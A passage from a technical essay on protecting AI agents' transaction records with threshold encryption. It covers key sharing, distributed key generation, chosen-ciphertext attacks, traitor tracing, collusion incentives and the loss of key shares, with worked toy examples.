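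Custodian 1 knows only that the line passes through 9 at z = 1. For each of the eleven possible secrets, exactly one slope makes that true, and all slopes were equally likely. The key share therefore gives no information about the secret, however much computing power its holder has. (In a group this small anyone can find 5 from the public key by trial. Real systems use groups with about 2²⁵⁶ elements.)

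Two custodians together can find f(0) by multiplying their key shares by fixed weights and adding the results. For custodians 1 and 3, the weights are 3/2 and −1/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 6, so the weights become 7 and 5. The sum is then 7·9 + 5·6 = 93, which is 5 modulo 11. The custodians must never compute this sum, because whoever did would have the key.

### Opening a record without the key

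Threshold ElGamal, which Das, Ren and Yang, in *Adaptively Secure Threshold ElGamal Decryption from DDH*, trace to Desmedt, does the same sum in the exponent. To seal a record, the sealer picks r = 3 and publishes C₁ = 2³ = 8. It also computes the mask, which is the public key raised to *r*: 9³ = 16 modulo 23. The record's symmetric key is a hash of the mask. Opening goes as follows:

1. The requester sends 8 to the custodians.
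2. Custodian 1 raises 8 to its key share and returns 8⁹ = 9. Custodian 3 returns 8⁶ = 13.
3. The requester applies the weights as exponents and multiplies: 9⁷ · 13⁵ = 4 · 4 = 16.

This works because the product equals 8 raised to 7·9 + 5·6, which is 8⁵, the same mask that the sealer computed. No machine held the number 5. The requester gets one mask, which opens one record. Working back from 8 and 9 to custodian 1's key share would require solving the discrete logarithm problem. Custodians 1 and 2 would use the weights 2 and 10 and also arrive at 16.

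For the pump records, the line becomes a polynomial of degree three, so any four of the seven points determine it. If custodians 1 to 4 respond, their weights are 4, −6, 4 and −1. Opening entries 310, 311 and 702 takes twelve decryption shares, which the custodians can produce without talking to one another. Shoup and Gennaro (2001), in *Securing Threshold Cryptosystems against Chosen Ciphertext Attack*, treat this independence as a practical requirement because it lets custodians work far apart over an ordinary network.

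### Making the key without a dealer

In the example, the dealer who chose the line knows the key. The dealer can promise to delete it, but nobody can verify the deletion. If a copy survives, dividing the key among seven custodians achieves little, because whoever has the copy can open every record sealed under that key without any custodian noticing.

In distributed key generation, every custodian acts as the dealer for one part of the key:

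1. Each custodian picks its own random line. Suppose the three lines are 3 + z, 6 + 5z and 7 + 9z.
2. Each privately sends every other custodian the value of its line at that custodian's number. Counting its own value, custodian 1 now has 4, 0 and 5.
3. Each adds up its values. Custodian 1 gets 9, and the others get 2 and 6.
4. Each publishes 2 raised to its line's constant term, which gives 8, 18 and 13. Their product modulo 23 is 9, the public key.

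The three lines add up to 5 + 4z, so the shares and the public key are the same as before. But nobody chose that line, and nobody has added 3, 6 and 7.

A dishonest custodian could send a wrong value in step 2, so each custodian also publishes 2 raised to the slope of its line, modulo 23. Custodian 3 publishes 13 and 6 for the line 7 + 9z. Custodian 1, which received 5 from it, checks that 2⁵ equals 13 · 6 modulo 23. Both are 9. If they differed, custodian 1 would complain publicly, and the others could disqualify custodian 3.

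This is Torben Pedersen's protocol, and it lets a dishonest custodian bias the key. The custodian can wait for the other contributions, compute the public key with and without its own contribution, and get itself disqualified if it prefers the key that excludes it. It doesn't learn the private key, but the key is no longer uniformly random. Gennaro, Jarecki and colleagues (2007) compare Pedersen's protocol with their own in *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* and prove that Pedersen's is still good enough for certain systems, such as threshold Schnorr signatures. ElGamal decryption relies on a stronger assumption than that proof does, so a record system should either use a protocol without the bias or have a proof that the bias is harmless to its own scheme.

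Seven custodians exchange 42 private values in step 2, which is a small job if they do it once, but the number grows with the square of the committee's size. On a network that doesn't guarantee timely delivery, such ceremonies tolerate fewer than a third of the participants being dishonest. That is at most two of the seven, although the finished key is supposed to withstand three. The custodians would therefore do better to run the ceremony at an agreed time, with everyone present and a fixed deadline for each step.

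### Proving that a decryption share is correct

If custodian 3 returned 12 instead of 13, the mask would come out as 3 and the record would decrypt to unreadable data. The requester couldn't tell whether custodian 1, custodian 3 or the sealer was to blame.

Each custodian therefore has a public value, 2 raised to its key share, which anyone can compute from the numbers published during key generation. For custodian 1 it is 2⁹ = 6. Custodian 1 sends its decryption share with a proof that the same exponent turns 2 into 6 and 8 into 9. This is the same kind of proof as Camenisch and Shoup's for ciphertexts. Custodian 1 picks a random number, say 8, and publishes 2⁸ = 3 and 8⁸ = 4. It then hashes everything so far to get a challenge, say 3, and answers with 8 + 3·9 = 35, which is 2 modulo 11. Anyone can check that 2² equals 3 · 6³ (both are 4) and that 8² equals 4 · 9³ (both are 18). In a group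 of realistic size, a custodian with a wrong decryption share has a negligible chance of passing.

The requester can discard a bad share, name the custodian that sent it, and ask another. *Context-Dependent Threshold Decryption and its Applications* (Boneh, Bünz and colleagues, 2025) requires that an honest custodian never be blamed for its share and that no two sets of valid shares yield different plaintexts. The losing side then can't get a different version of entry 702 by asking four other custodians.

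### Altered ciphertexts

Plain ElGamal does not protect against the staged dispute described earlier, in which a competitor gets the custodians to open an altered copy of entry 703. In the small example, the competitor finds C₁ = 8 in the public log, multiplies it by 2, and publishes an entry of its own containing 16 followed by random bytes. The custodians have never seen this ciphertext, and its owner consents to opening it, so they return decryption shares that combine to 16⁵ = 6. The competitor divides 6 by the public key, 9, and gets 16, the mask of entry 703. The competitor's own entry decrypts to noise, which it can blame on a software fault.

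Cryptographers call this a chosen-ciphertext attack. Many ordinary encryption schemes stop it by testing the plaintext at the end of decryption and withholding it if the test fails. Shoup and Gennaro explain that this doesn't work with threshold decryption, because nobody can run the test until the decryption shares have been combined, and by then the attacker has seen them. Custodians need a check that they can run on the ciphertext alone, before they use their key shares.

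In the more efficient of their two schemes, TDH2, the sealer also raises another fixed generator to the power *r* and proves that both published values have the same exponent. The hash in the proof also covers the encrypted record, so nobody can reuse the proof with another ciphertext. To build a valid proof for 16, the competitor would need the exponent *r* + 1, and only the sealer knows *r*. With 32-byte group elements, this adds about 96 bytes to each record. Shoup and Gennaro found no way to justify the claim, made in several papers, that a simpler scheme is secure against this attack. In that scheme, the sealer proves only that it knows *r*. Production systems for encrypted blockchain transactions now require security against this attack. For example, zkSecurity listed it among the goals of its audit for the Aptos blockchain. It is at least as necessary for agent records, because anyone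 who can write to the log can also start a dispute.

The hash also covers the ciphertext's label. In Shoup and Gennaro's wiretap example, the label on an encrypted call gives the two parties and the time, and the custodians decrypt only if these match the person and period named in a court order. If there were a single key holder, the sender could put a copy of the label inside the plaintext, and the key holder could compare the two after decrypting. That check comes too late with several custodians, because a dishonest one would already have read the plaintext. Besides the release condition, the label on entry 702 could name the buyer, the seller, the date and who may receive the plaintext.

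Their proof covers an attacker who decides which custodians to corrupt before the key exists. An attacker who wants years of purchasing records would more likely watch the custodians first and then target the ones with the worst security. The proof does not cover this second attacker, but no attack that exploits the gap is known. Shoup (2025), in *Back to the future*, proves that a small modification of TDH2 is secure against an attacker who can choose custodians to corrupt at any time. One variant can replace TDH2 in a running system without changing the public key, so custodians could still open records already in the log. Das and colleagues also modify TDH2, with a similar result.

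### Choosing a committee without a ceremony

A purchasing agent may find a seller it has never dealt with and place an order a second later. Seven custodians can't hold a key ceremony for every new pair of buyer and seller. One standing committee with a single key could serve all of them, but every pair would have to trust the same seven custodians, and any four of them together could read everyone's records.

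With silent threshold encryption, each custodian generates a key pair alone and publishes the public half, so the custodians never hold a joint ceremony. The two agents could agree on seven custodians from a directory during their first exchange, and the sealer would compute the joint public key from the seven published keys by a fixed public formula. The sealer could also choose the threshold for each record, perhaps two custodians for a routine quote and five for a medical file.

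*Threshold Encryption with Silent Setup* (Garg, Kolonelos and colleagues, 2024) gave the first construction efficient enough to use. The ciphertext includes a random tag, and a custodian's decryption share is its signature on that tag. Anyone with enough signatures from custodians on the list can satisfy a set of equations that the sealer built into the ciphertext, and so compute the record's symmetric key.

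For a committee of 512, Garg and colleagues measured 7 milliseconds to encrypt, 2.5 to compute a decryption share and 130 to combine the shares. The ciphertext is 768 bytes regardless of the committee's size, about eight times as large as with plain ElGamal. For 1,024 records, that comes to about 790 KB and seven seconds of computing, which almost any business could handle, though each ciphertext is larger than a whole Sello receipt. Each custodian's public key is 24 KB because it has to work with up to 511 others, so an agent using seven custodians would download 168 KB of keys.

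The scheme also has drawbacks other than size. It needs a common set of public parameters derived from a secret number that nobody may keep, so it still requires one setup ceremony, though a single ceremony can serve everyone. Its security proof assumes an attacker can use the group only through its basic operations. A decryption share is a signature on the tag alone, so a competitor could copy the tag of entry 703 into its own entry, have the custodians sign it, and use the resulting shares to open entry 703. To prevent this, a record system would have to add a public validity check like the one in TDH2.

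Later schemes relax some of these limits. Waters and Wu (2025), in *Silent Threshold Cryptography from Pairings*, reduce the ciphertext to four group elements and a short tag, without relying on the idealised model of the attacker. They also allow rules beyond a simple count, such as requiring two custodians from the buyer's list and two from the seller's, which would suit strangers who can't agree on a neutral committee. Hall-Andersen, Simkin and Wagner (2025), in *Silent Threshold Encryption with One-Shot Adaptive Security*, need weaker assumptions, and their scheme turns a 1 MB file into 1.072 MB. But it leaves a gap between the number of custodians who can't open a record and the number who can, which is tolerable for a committee of hundreds but hardly for one of seven. Champion, Wu and Yamada (2026), in *Silent Threshold Encryption from Lattices*, give a lattice-based version whose ciphertexts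 grow with the threshold.

Small committees can use a much simpler method, which Champion and colleagues mention as the trivial one. The sealer encrypts one share to each custodian's ordinary public key, as in the publicly verifiable secret sharing described earlier but without the proofs. With common encryption software, each encrypted share takes about 80 bytes, so seven take about 560, less than the 768 bytes of the ciphertext in Garg and colleagues' silent scheme. The silent scheme is smaller only with ten or more custodians. For agents that meet a new counterparty every hour and pick five or seven custodians each time, the simple method is probably the better choice, with the proofs added where third parties depend on the records.

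### Tying decryption shares to one release order

Suppose the buyer's lawyers ask to open entry 702 for private settlement talks. Two custodians agree and five refuse. A month later the seller asks to have the same entry put in a public court file, and two other custodians agree. Both requests have failed, but four valid decryption shares for entry 702 now exist, and anyone who collects them can open it.

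Boneh and colleagues use a dead man's switch to illustrate the problem. Bob encrypts his password to a group of trustees and pings them every day, and any trustee who doesn't receive a ping sends a decryption share to Bob's heirs. If half the required number of trustees miss Monday's ping and a different half miss Wednesday's, the heirs can read the password even though Bob is in good health. Their main application is blockchains, where validators voting for two competing blocks can together release enough shares to expose a transaction that neither block has settled.

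Their solution adds a context, a piece of data that each custodian supplies when it computes a decryption share. Shares can be combined only if they have the same context. Bob's trustees would use the day's date. For agent records, the context could be the hash of the release order, the document stating which entries to open, for whom and why. This context is set only once a dispute arises, whereas the label is fixed when the seller seals the record.

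To make this work, each custodian also holds a share of the number zero. In the small example these shares could be points on the line 3z, so custodian 1 holds 3 and custodian 3 holds 9. The custodians hash the ciphertext, its label and the order to a group element, and each multiplies its usual decryption share by that element raised to its share of zero. Suppose order A hashes to 3. Custodian 1 returns 9 · 3³ = 13, and custodian 3 returns 13 · 3⁹ = 4. Combining these with the usual weights gives 13⁷ · 4⁵ = 16, the right mask, because the weighted shares of zero add up to zero and the extra factors cancel. If custodian 3 instead answers order B, which hashes to 12, it returns 13 · 12⁹ = 6. Combining that with custodian 1's answer gives 18, which is the wrong mask, so the record can't be decrypted.

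The scheme also gives custodians a stronger guarantee when they disagree. Shoup and Gennaro's definition guarantees secrecy only as long as no honest custodian has issued a decryption share for the record. Boneh and colleagues guarantee it as long as, for each order, the corrupt custodians and the honest ones who answered it total fewer than four. Entry 702 therefore stays secret if one custodian is corrupt and two honest ones approve the buyer's request. Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025), in *Threshold Public-Key Encryption*, found that once an attacker has seen some honest decryption shares for the target ciphertext, a scheme can be secure with the maximum number of corrupt custodians but insecure with fewer. Many earlier papers had proved security only for the maximum number.

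Custodians could adopt contexts for records that sealers have already encrypted, because Boneh and colleagues also give a general add-on that leaves the public key and the encryption unchanged. With this add-on, each custodian locks its ordinary decryption share under a key specific to the ciphertext and the order, and four custodians have to take part before anyone can unlock any of the shares. In either version, all four must answer exactly the same document. If a clerk corrects a date in the order, its hash changes, and the custodians who had already answered have to answer again.

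None of this restrains four custodians who agree to ignore the rules. Without any order to do so, they can use their ordinary key shares, leave out the extra factor, and open any record sealed under the key. Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, point out that such a group could also sell a working decryption key that doesn't reveal who sold it. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When One Leak Pays Forever*, conclude that contexts restrain a full quorum only if the key shares sit in modules that decrypt nothing outside the current context, and if the system replaces those modules as soon as a leak becomes public.

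## Choosing custodians who will not collude

Contexts and labels can't stop four custodians who agree to cheat, so the buyer and the seller have to pick seven who are unlikely to collude. They can also try to make cheating unprofitable, which cryptographers have studied mostly for encrypted blockchain transactions.

### The chance of a corrupt quorum

Suppose each custodian turns corrupt with probability *p* at some time during the life of the key, through bribery, hacking or coercion, and that this happens independently for each of them. The probability that at least *t* of *n* custodians are corrupt is

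P = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from t to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* custodians out of *n*. For p = 5%, the term for exactly four corrupt custodians out of seven is 35 · 0.05⁴ · 0.95³, or 0.000188. The terms for five, six and seven add only 0.000006. The total is about 0.0002, or one chance in 5,200.

The 5% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. At 10%, the probability of a corrupt quorum rises fourteenfold to 0.0027. In theory, adding custodians helps a great deal. With thirteen custodians, a threshold of seven, and a 5% chance that each is corrupt, the probability of a corrupt quorum is about one in a million.

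These numbers all assume that custodians turn corrupt independently. If there is a 1% chance that one owner, cloud provider or court gains control of four of the seven custodians, that is about fifty times as likely as four or more turning corrupt independently. Shared control of fewer than four custodians also raises the risk. The table assumes a 1% chance that a shared controller turns corrupt and corrupts its custodians too, and otherwise a 5% chance that each custodian turns corrupt on its own.

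| Custodians under one controller | Chance of a corrupt quorum |
|---|---|
| none | 0.02% |
| two | 0.04% |
| three | 0.2% |
| four | 1.0% |

In a 4-of-7 committee, a controller with three custodians needs only one more, and the chance that at least one of the other four is corrupt is 19%. A reasonable rule is to allow each controller at most two custodians.

### Who counts as a controller

Seven custodians with different company names can still be under shared control in several ways. A court can order every custodian in its territory to produce decryption shares, even if nobody has met the release condition. Allowing at most two custodians per country spreads the seven across at least four countries. Custodians may also have the same parent company, large investor or machine operator. If four custodians keep readable key shares on one cloud provider's servers, an intruder at that provider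 can open the records.

Shared software is a risk that is easy to overlook. If seven unrelated firms install the same custodian program with automatic updates, one malicious update could expose all seven key shares. Limiting each implementation to two custodians would require four implementations. This is probably the hardest criterion to meet, because somebody has to write and audit each one.

A custodian that earns most of its fees from the seller has a reason to please the seller. The two sides can reduce this incentive by paying equal fees into a common fund in advance. Custodians should also have no interest in the dispute, which excludes each side's competitors, insurers, lenders and lawyers. If the seller may name three custodians and all three are loyal to it, it needs only one of the remaining four to collude with them. Each side should therefore name at most two, leaving three whom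 both accept.

The internet's naming system has a rule of this kind. Members of the technical community take part in ceremonies for the key that signs the system's root, and they help activate the hardware module that stores the key. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, people directly affiliated with PTI, ICANN or VeriSign, the organisations that run the root, can't take this role. The rule covers one kind of interest, and a committee for agent records would also need rules for the others.

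Two agents choosing custodians from a directory could check all of this automatically, provided that someone other than the custodians verifies the entries. A takeover can later put four custodians under one owner, so somebody has to repeat the check and replace custodians who no longer pass.

### Selling access without leaving a name

If a competitor offers money for the buyer's records, four custodians in ordinary threshold decryption can accept with little risk. In the two-of-three example, custodians 1 and 2 can compute both the private key and custodian 3's share.

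A colluding quorum of custodians can sell a competitor the key, which carries no trace of them. Because Shamir's method lets any quorum compute everyone's share, they can instead sell custodian 1's share together with custodian 3's. If a whistleblower later reveals what the competitor bought, the evidence points to custodian 3, who did nothing. Boneh and colleagues, who introduced threshold traitor tracing in a 2024 paper, conclude there that recovered key shares prove nothing about who sold them. A traceable scheme has to give custodians keys that even a full quorum can't compute for one another.

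### Tracing a decoder

Careful sellers would hand over a decoder, a program that takes a ciphertext and returns the plaintext, with its inner workings scrambled. The tracer, meaning whoever investigates the leak, therefore ignores the code and only feeds the decoder test ciphertexts. The scheme by Boneh and colleagues works as follows:

1. At setup, each custodian is assigned a codeword, a long string of 0s and 1s. Every position in the string has a left and a right version of the custodian's key share. The custodian gets the left one if its bit there is 0 and the right one if it is 1.
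2. To seal a record, the sealer picks a random position and makes a ciphertext with a left half and a right half. Any four custodians can open it, whichever halves their shares fit.
3. To trace a decoder, the tracer makes ciphertexts for one position and replaces the right half with junk. If all the sellers have left shares there, the decoder can't detect the junk and works as usual, and the tracer writes down 0. If the decoder fails, at least one seller has a right share, and the tracer writes down 1.
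4. After repeating this for every position, the tracer has a string that mixes the sellers' codewords. An algorithm for the code then finds at least one codeword that went into the mix.

If two sellers have the codewords 00110 and 10100, for example, the codewords agree in the second, third and fifth places, so the string can only be 00100, 00110, 10100 or 10110. The designers choose the set of codewords so that such mixtures can be traced to someone who contributed.

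The tracer outputs a list of one or more custodians, all of whom are guilty except with negligible probability. This holds even for an unreliable decoder, as long as it can distinguish a ciphertext's true symmetric key from a random one noticeably more often than by guessing.

Ciphertexts stay short, but each custodian has to store one key share per position. The number of positions grows a little faster than the square of the number of custodians, and for seven custodians it would be in the thousands. A company paid to keep keys can easily store that many.

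Fewer than four custodians can also sell a useful decoder. Two of them could build one that needs two more decryption shares, which a competitor might collect from openings that others had approved. Boneh and colleagues can trace such a decoder if it works whenever it has enough shares. If it works only with exactly the missing number, they can't trace it in large committees, because almost no combination the tracer tries will fit. They can then only confirm a suspicion about a particular group. In a committee of seven, though, the tracer could try all 21 possible pairs, ten of which would work.

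### Later tracing schemes

The 2024 scheme has no protection against the chosen-ciphertext attacks described earlier. Adding a public validity check like the one in TDH2 would break tracing, because the decoder could run the same check and reject the tracer's half-junk ciphertexts. A system for sealed records would need both chosen-ciphertext security and tracing, which Bhattacharyya, Bormet and colleagues combine in *CCA-Secure Traceable Threshold (ID-based) Encryption and Application*.

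*Optimal Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2025) reduces the size of the keys and ciphertexts. In earlier schemes, either the keys or the ciphertexts grew at least as fast as the cube root of the number of custodians, unless the scheme relied on a general method for scrambling programs. In the new scheme, both grow only as a power of the logarithm of that number. This matters for a blockchain with thousands of validators, but makes little difference with seven custodians, because the cube root of seven is less than two.

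Public tracing is more relevant to a small committee. The 2024 scheme uses a secret tracing key, and whoever holds it could protect a guilty custodian by refusing to trace. Canard, Papon and Phan (2025) removed the need for a secret key in *Public Traceability in Threshold Decryption*, so the buyer, the seller or a journalist could run the test. Their codewords use a larger alphabet than 0 and 1, and each ciphertext has one part per letter. As the tracer replaces the parts with junk one after another, the decoder's success rate falls from high to almost nothing. A marked drop when a part is replaced identifies the letter for that position. Canard, Papon and Phan presented a lattice-based version, *Threshold Traitor Tracing with Public Traceability*, in August 2026.

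Most schemes catch only one seller, although at least four must have taken part. In *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing*, Boneh, Partap and Zhandry (2026) prove that with all existing techniques, a scheme that catches nearly the whole quorum needs ciphertexts that grow at least in proportion to the threshold. Under strong assumptions, they also construct a scheme that catches *t* sellers with ciphertexts that grow with *t*². For a threshold of four, this is a factor of sixteen, which may be acceptable for short records.

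None of these schemes catches four custodians who keep the decoder and run an anonymous decryption service. The competitor sends in the ciphertext of entry 703 and gets back the plaintext. The custodians remember earlier requests, unlike a decoder that someone can reset and test again, so they can stop answering as soon as they see a malformed ciphertext. Boneh and colleagues argue that such a service would attract few customers in blockchain trading, because its operators would read each transaction first and could take the profit themselves. That argument is much weaker for agent records, because a competitor who wants to know what the buyer pays for pumps loses nothing if four custodians learn it too.

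### How large the penalty has to be

A custodian might deposit money that it forfeits if someone proves it leaked. Lin and colleagues work out how large the forfeit has to be when one sale keeps paying for years. Let v_r be what a group of custodians can earn from access to the records of period *r*, and let δ, at most 1, be the discount on income that comes one period later. A leak in period *t* is then worth

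Λ_t = Σ δ^(r−t) · v_r, summed over the periods *r* that the leak reaches.

The group does best by behaving honestly exactly when its expected penalty for colluding is at least Λ_t for every possible *t*. If tracing succeeds with probability *q* and the fine is *f*, the expected penalty is q · f.

In their example, each period is worth $50,000 and δ is 0.95. The expected penalty has to be $50,000 if the leak reaches one period, about $185,000 if it reaches four, and $1 million if the leaked key works forever. Tracing that succeeds 40% of the time, with a fine of $500,000, gives an expected penalty of $200,000. That is enough for four periods but only a fifth of what the permanent key requires.

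If all four sellers pay, each needs to deposit a quarter of the total. If the tracer can name only one of them, that custodian's deposit has to cover the total, because the others can compensate it out of the proceeds. Catching several sellers would therefore allow much smaller deposits.

This calculation counts only the current period and later ones, which suits blockchain transactions because they soon become public anyway. Lin and colleagues note that ballots are never published, so a leaked key also opens those from past elections, and the formula gives only a minimum for them. Sealed agent records resemble ballots in this respect. The following figures extend the rule to archives, a case their paper doesn't calculate.

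Suppose the custodians use one key for 72 months, and a competitor would pay $2,000 for each month of the buyer's records, old or new. Four custodians sell the key after 60 months. The ciphertexts of those 60 months are still in the public log and their contents are still secret, so the key opens all 72 months of records. The sale is therefore worth $144,000, compared with $24,000 for the 12 months to come alone. Records of prices may lose value as they age, though medical records might lose almost none. If a month's records lose half their value every year, the 60 past months are worth about as much as 17 new ones, and the sale brings about $59,000.

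In month 73, after the key is retired, no new records arrive, but four former custodians can still sell the complete archive. Their deposits therefore have to stay locked for as long as the records are sensitive, which may be much longer than the custodians expected.

Using a new key for each month's records limits what colluding custodians can sell only if they destroy their old key shares. Custodians who keep them can sell them all in one package, so a sale after 60 months still exposes 60 months of records. If the parties must raise disputes within six months, and custodians destroy each month's shares after that, a sale exposes at most seven months and brings $14,000. Nobody can check that a custodian deleted its copy, but it is enough if any four of the seven did. Destroying the shares also makes older records unreadable for everyone, including a warehouse worker who learns only in the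 third year what injured him.

Choosing different custodians for each business relationship also limits how many records corrupt custodians can sell, because four of them can then sell only the records of pairs that chose all four. This takes no extra ceremony with silent setup or separately encrypted shares.

The model assumes that everyone learns of the leak and that the guilty custodians lose their posts. If nobody identifies them, as when four custodians quietly sell one record at a time, they will also receive next month's key shares and can keep selling.

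### Paying custodians to inform

A system can reward a colluder who betrays the others, rather than rely on an outsider to find a decoder. In *Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow* (Mangipudi, Lu and Kate, 2021), every escrow agent deposits cryptocurrency before the service starts. Anyone who obtains a certain secret key can transfer the deposits. The user arranges what each agent knows so that if the agents decrypt a message early, at least one of them can take all the others' deposits. An agent who considers colluding therefore has to expect a partner to take its deposit, and in the paper's analysis, rational agents stay honest.

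It is hard to ensure that collusion always leaves evidence. Having the sealer sign each share is not enough, even though anyone caught with another custodian's signed share could then prove that it leaked. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Secret Sharing with Snitching*. The colluders can remove the signatures before they exchange shares, or use multiparty computation to recover the secret without seeing each other's shares. A dishonest sealer, who knows every signed share, could also frame an innocent custodian by giving that custodian's share to a friendly one.

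Their own scheme requires a huge number of hash computations to recover the secret. A single machine can do these quickly, but multiparty computation would be impractically slow. Someone therefore has to do the work on their own machine, and the scheme ensures that at least one colluder ends up with evidence against another. A public program on a blockchain acts as judge:

1. The custodians pay deposits into the program.
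2. The sealer divides the secret among them.
3. If anyone submits valid evidence before the permitted opening, the program confiscates the accused custodian's deposit.

Dziembowski and colleagues also require that nobody can frame an honest custodian, even if the sealer and all the other custodians work together. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) extend the protection to cases where colluders have help from a trusted third party, such as another blockchain program.

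For agent records, the judge would have to know which openings the release condition allows, because an honest opening also combines the shares. The scheme fails if one party controls four custodians, because that party can recover the secret without an accomplice who could inform on it. Rewards for informers therefore can't replace the limit of two custodians per controller.

### When colluders write contracts too

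Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Omertà*, found a weakness in every reward of this kind. Because the colluders know the rules in advance, they can set up their own blockchain contract. Each pays a pledge into it, and the contract destroys the pledges if anyone informs. This is possible even if informers stay anonymous, because the contract only needs to detect that someone informed.

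If each custodian has deposited *D*, an informer in a group of *t* colluders can gain at most about (t − 1)·D from the others' deposits. The colluders can cancel this gain by making pledges of that size against informing. Kelkar and colleagues prove that no reward scheme with fixed deposits can withstand pledges this large, even if the evidence identifies every colluder. There is therefore no unconditional protection against colluders who can bind one another by contract.

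Larger deposits restore part of it. Suppose each of the four sellers would earn *V* from the leak. Kelkar and colleagues propose that every custodian deposit a little more than *V* + γ, where γ is a safety margin. If any reports arrive, the contract confiscates all the deposits. It pays the informer almost four deposits' worth if there is exactly one report, and pays nobody if there are two or more. To get around this, each colluder must pledge more than (*t* − 1)·γ.

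With the $144,000 archive, *V* is $36,000. If γ is $10,000, each custodian deposits $46,000. The colluders' cheapest plan is to let one of them inform and then share the reward. Each of the other three has earned $36,000 and lost $46,000, so each needs $10,000 to break even. They can rely on getting it only if the informer has pledged $30,000 beforehand.

In a group of 1,000 colluders, a margin of $1,000 would force each one to pledge about $1 million. With four colluders, each pledge is only three times the margin, and four companies about to share $144,000 can probably find $30,000 each for a few weeks. The scheme does rather little for a small committee, so with seven custodians I would put more weight on independence than on deposits.

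The contract also confiscates the deposits of the three custodians who did nothing wrong, which could make honest companies reluctant to serve. Gong, Kate and colleagues (2025) design penalties under which custodians who didn't collude lose nothing, but their method restricts which groups of custodians may open a secret, so the contract could no longer let any four of the seven open it.

Setting the deposit also requires knowing *V*. Kelkar and colleagues think this is feasible for a wallet with a known balance or for blockchain trading, where past profits can be studied, but not for threshold decryption in general, where a plaintext could be worth any amount. They suggest that the client name the loss it wants covered and pay a premium, as with insurance. The buyer could name a loss for its purchase prices, but hardly for a record that turns out to reveal a ten-million-dollar fraud.

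Their most hopeful result is that a customer who buys an unlogged answer, from the kind of service that defeats tracing, can sometimes prove that it received one and report the service for a reward. The custodians could demand a pledge from the customer, but while their own deposits stay locked they could never return it, because the customer could then report them. Few competitors would leave money locked up permanently in exchange for a month of pump prices.

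The last step of this argument fails for sealed records, because the seller already knows the contents of entry 703, the salt and the random number used for encryption, so it can produce everything a decryption would reveal. If the plaintext counted as evidence, the seller could accuse seven honest custodians and collect the reward. Kelkar and colleagues describe the same problem for services that back up a key the client also knows, but they don't solve it. Dziembowski and colleagues require that honest parties can't be framed. For sealed records, this means that evidence of collusion has to include something the sealer can't make. However, their scheme divides up individual secrets and doesn't cover a committee that uses one key for a whole archive.

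## Lost shares, departing custodians and resharing

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the professional body of academic cryptographers, could not decrypt the result of its election. Members voted for seven posts from 17 October to 16 November, according to the technology news site DIGIT. They used Helios, an online system that encrypts every ballot. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and Helios needed all three parts. One trustee had irretrievably lost his part, which IACR (2025) called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The association voided the vote and ran it again with the same candidates from 21 November to 20 December. It also adopted a 2-of-3 rule and promised the trustees a written procedure.

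Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, names the trustee who lost the key as Moti Yung. Yung had co-written a well-known 1995 method for repairing lost key shares, so expertise evidently does not prevent this kind of accident.

If too many custodians lose their key shares, entry 702 stays sealed for good. IACR's members could vote again, but the buyer's and seller's agents can't repeat a month of calls, so the buyer would depend on the seller to produce the original record and its salt.

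### Why one lost key was enough

Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira describe in *REACTIVE* how Helios makes its election key. Each trustee generates an ordinary key pair alone, and the software multiplies the public keys together, so decryption requires every trustee's private key. Generating the key this way takes about a dozen lines of Python, which an expert can check during the ceremony. Generating a threshold key takes much more code and several rounds of private messages, so the trustees have to be present together or come back several times.

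Three trustees around a table have an easier way to get a 2-of-3 rule. Each gives a copy of its key to the trustee on its left, so any two hold all three keys. In a 4-of-7 committee, the same method would let two custodians open everything. If every custodian passed a copy of its key share to the next one, custodian 1 would hold shares 1 and 7, and custodian 3 would hold shares 3 and 2, giving them the four shares required.

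### Loss against collusion

A *t*-of-*n* committee can't open anything once it has lost more than n − t key shares. If each custodian loses its share with probability ℓ, independently of the others, the probability of this is

L = Σ C(n, j) · ℓʲ · (1 − ℓ)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from n − t + 1 to n

This is the collusion formula with a different starting point. The table uses an assumed 10% chance that each custodian loses its share over the life of the key and an assumed 5% chance that it turns corrupt in that time.

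| Rule | Too few shares left to open | Corrupt quorum |
|---|---|---|
| one key holder | 10% | 5% |
| 3-of-3 | 27% | 0.01% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 3-of-7 | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.27% | 0.02% |
| 5-of-7 | 2.6% | 0.0006% |
| 7-of-13 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

On these assumptions, IACR's new rule makes a failed opening about ten times less likely. But it also lets two corrupt trustees collude, and having two corrupt trustees is nearly sixty times more likely than having three. Readers of Schneier's post pointed out that the old rule existed to stop two trustees from colluding. One suggested a 3-of-5 rule, which would still stop any two from colluding and could survive the loss of two keys.

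With seven custodians, raising the threshold from four to five makes a corrupt quorum about thirty times less likely and a failed opening nine times more likely. For the pump records, a threshold of four looks about right. A hospital that fears leaks more than lost evidence might choose five.

The table covers only lost shares, but a custodian with an intact share may fail to provide it. It may refuse because its lawyers read the release condition differently, or because the seller has paid it to refuse. It may go bankrupt, and the liquidator may wipe its servers. If the owner of a one-person firm dies, nobody else may know the passphrase. If these causes raise each custodian's chance of being unavailable from 10% to 15%, a 4-of-7 committee fails 1.2% of the time instead of 0.27%. Some of these failures only delay an opening, because a court can compel a custodian that refuses but still has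 its share.

Several custodians can also fail together. If four of them rent servers from one cloud provider, a 1% chance that the provider deletes their accounts matters more than the independent losses combined. Limiting each controller to two custodians reduces this risk as well as the risk of collusion. If a shared failure destroys two shares, the committee can still open records unless at least two of the other five are also missing, which has a probability of 8%.

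Losses also build up over time. Suppose each custodian has a 2% chance per year of losing its share, and nobody replaces lost shares. The probability that a 4-of-7 committee can no longer open anything is 0.2% after five years and 8% after fifteen.

### Replacing every share while keeping the key

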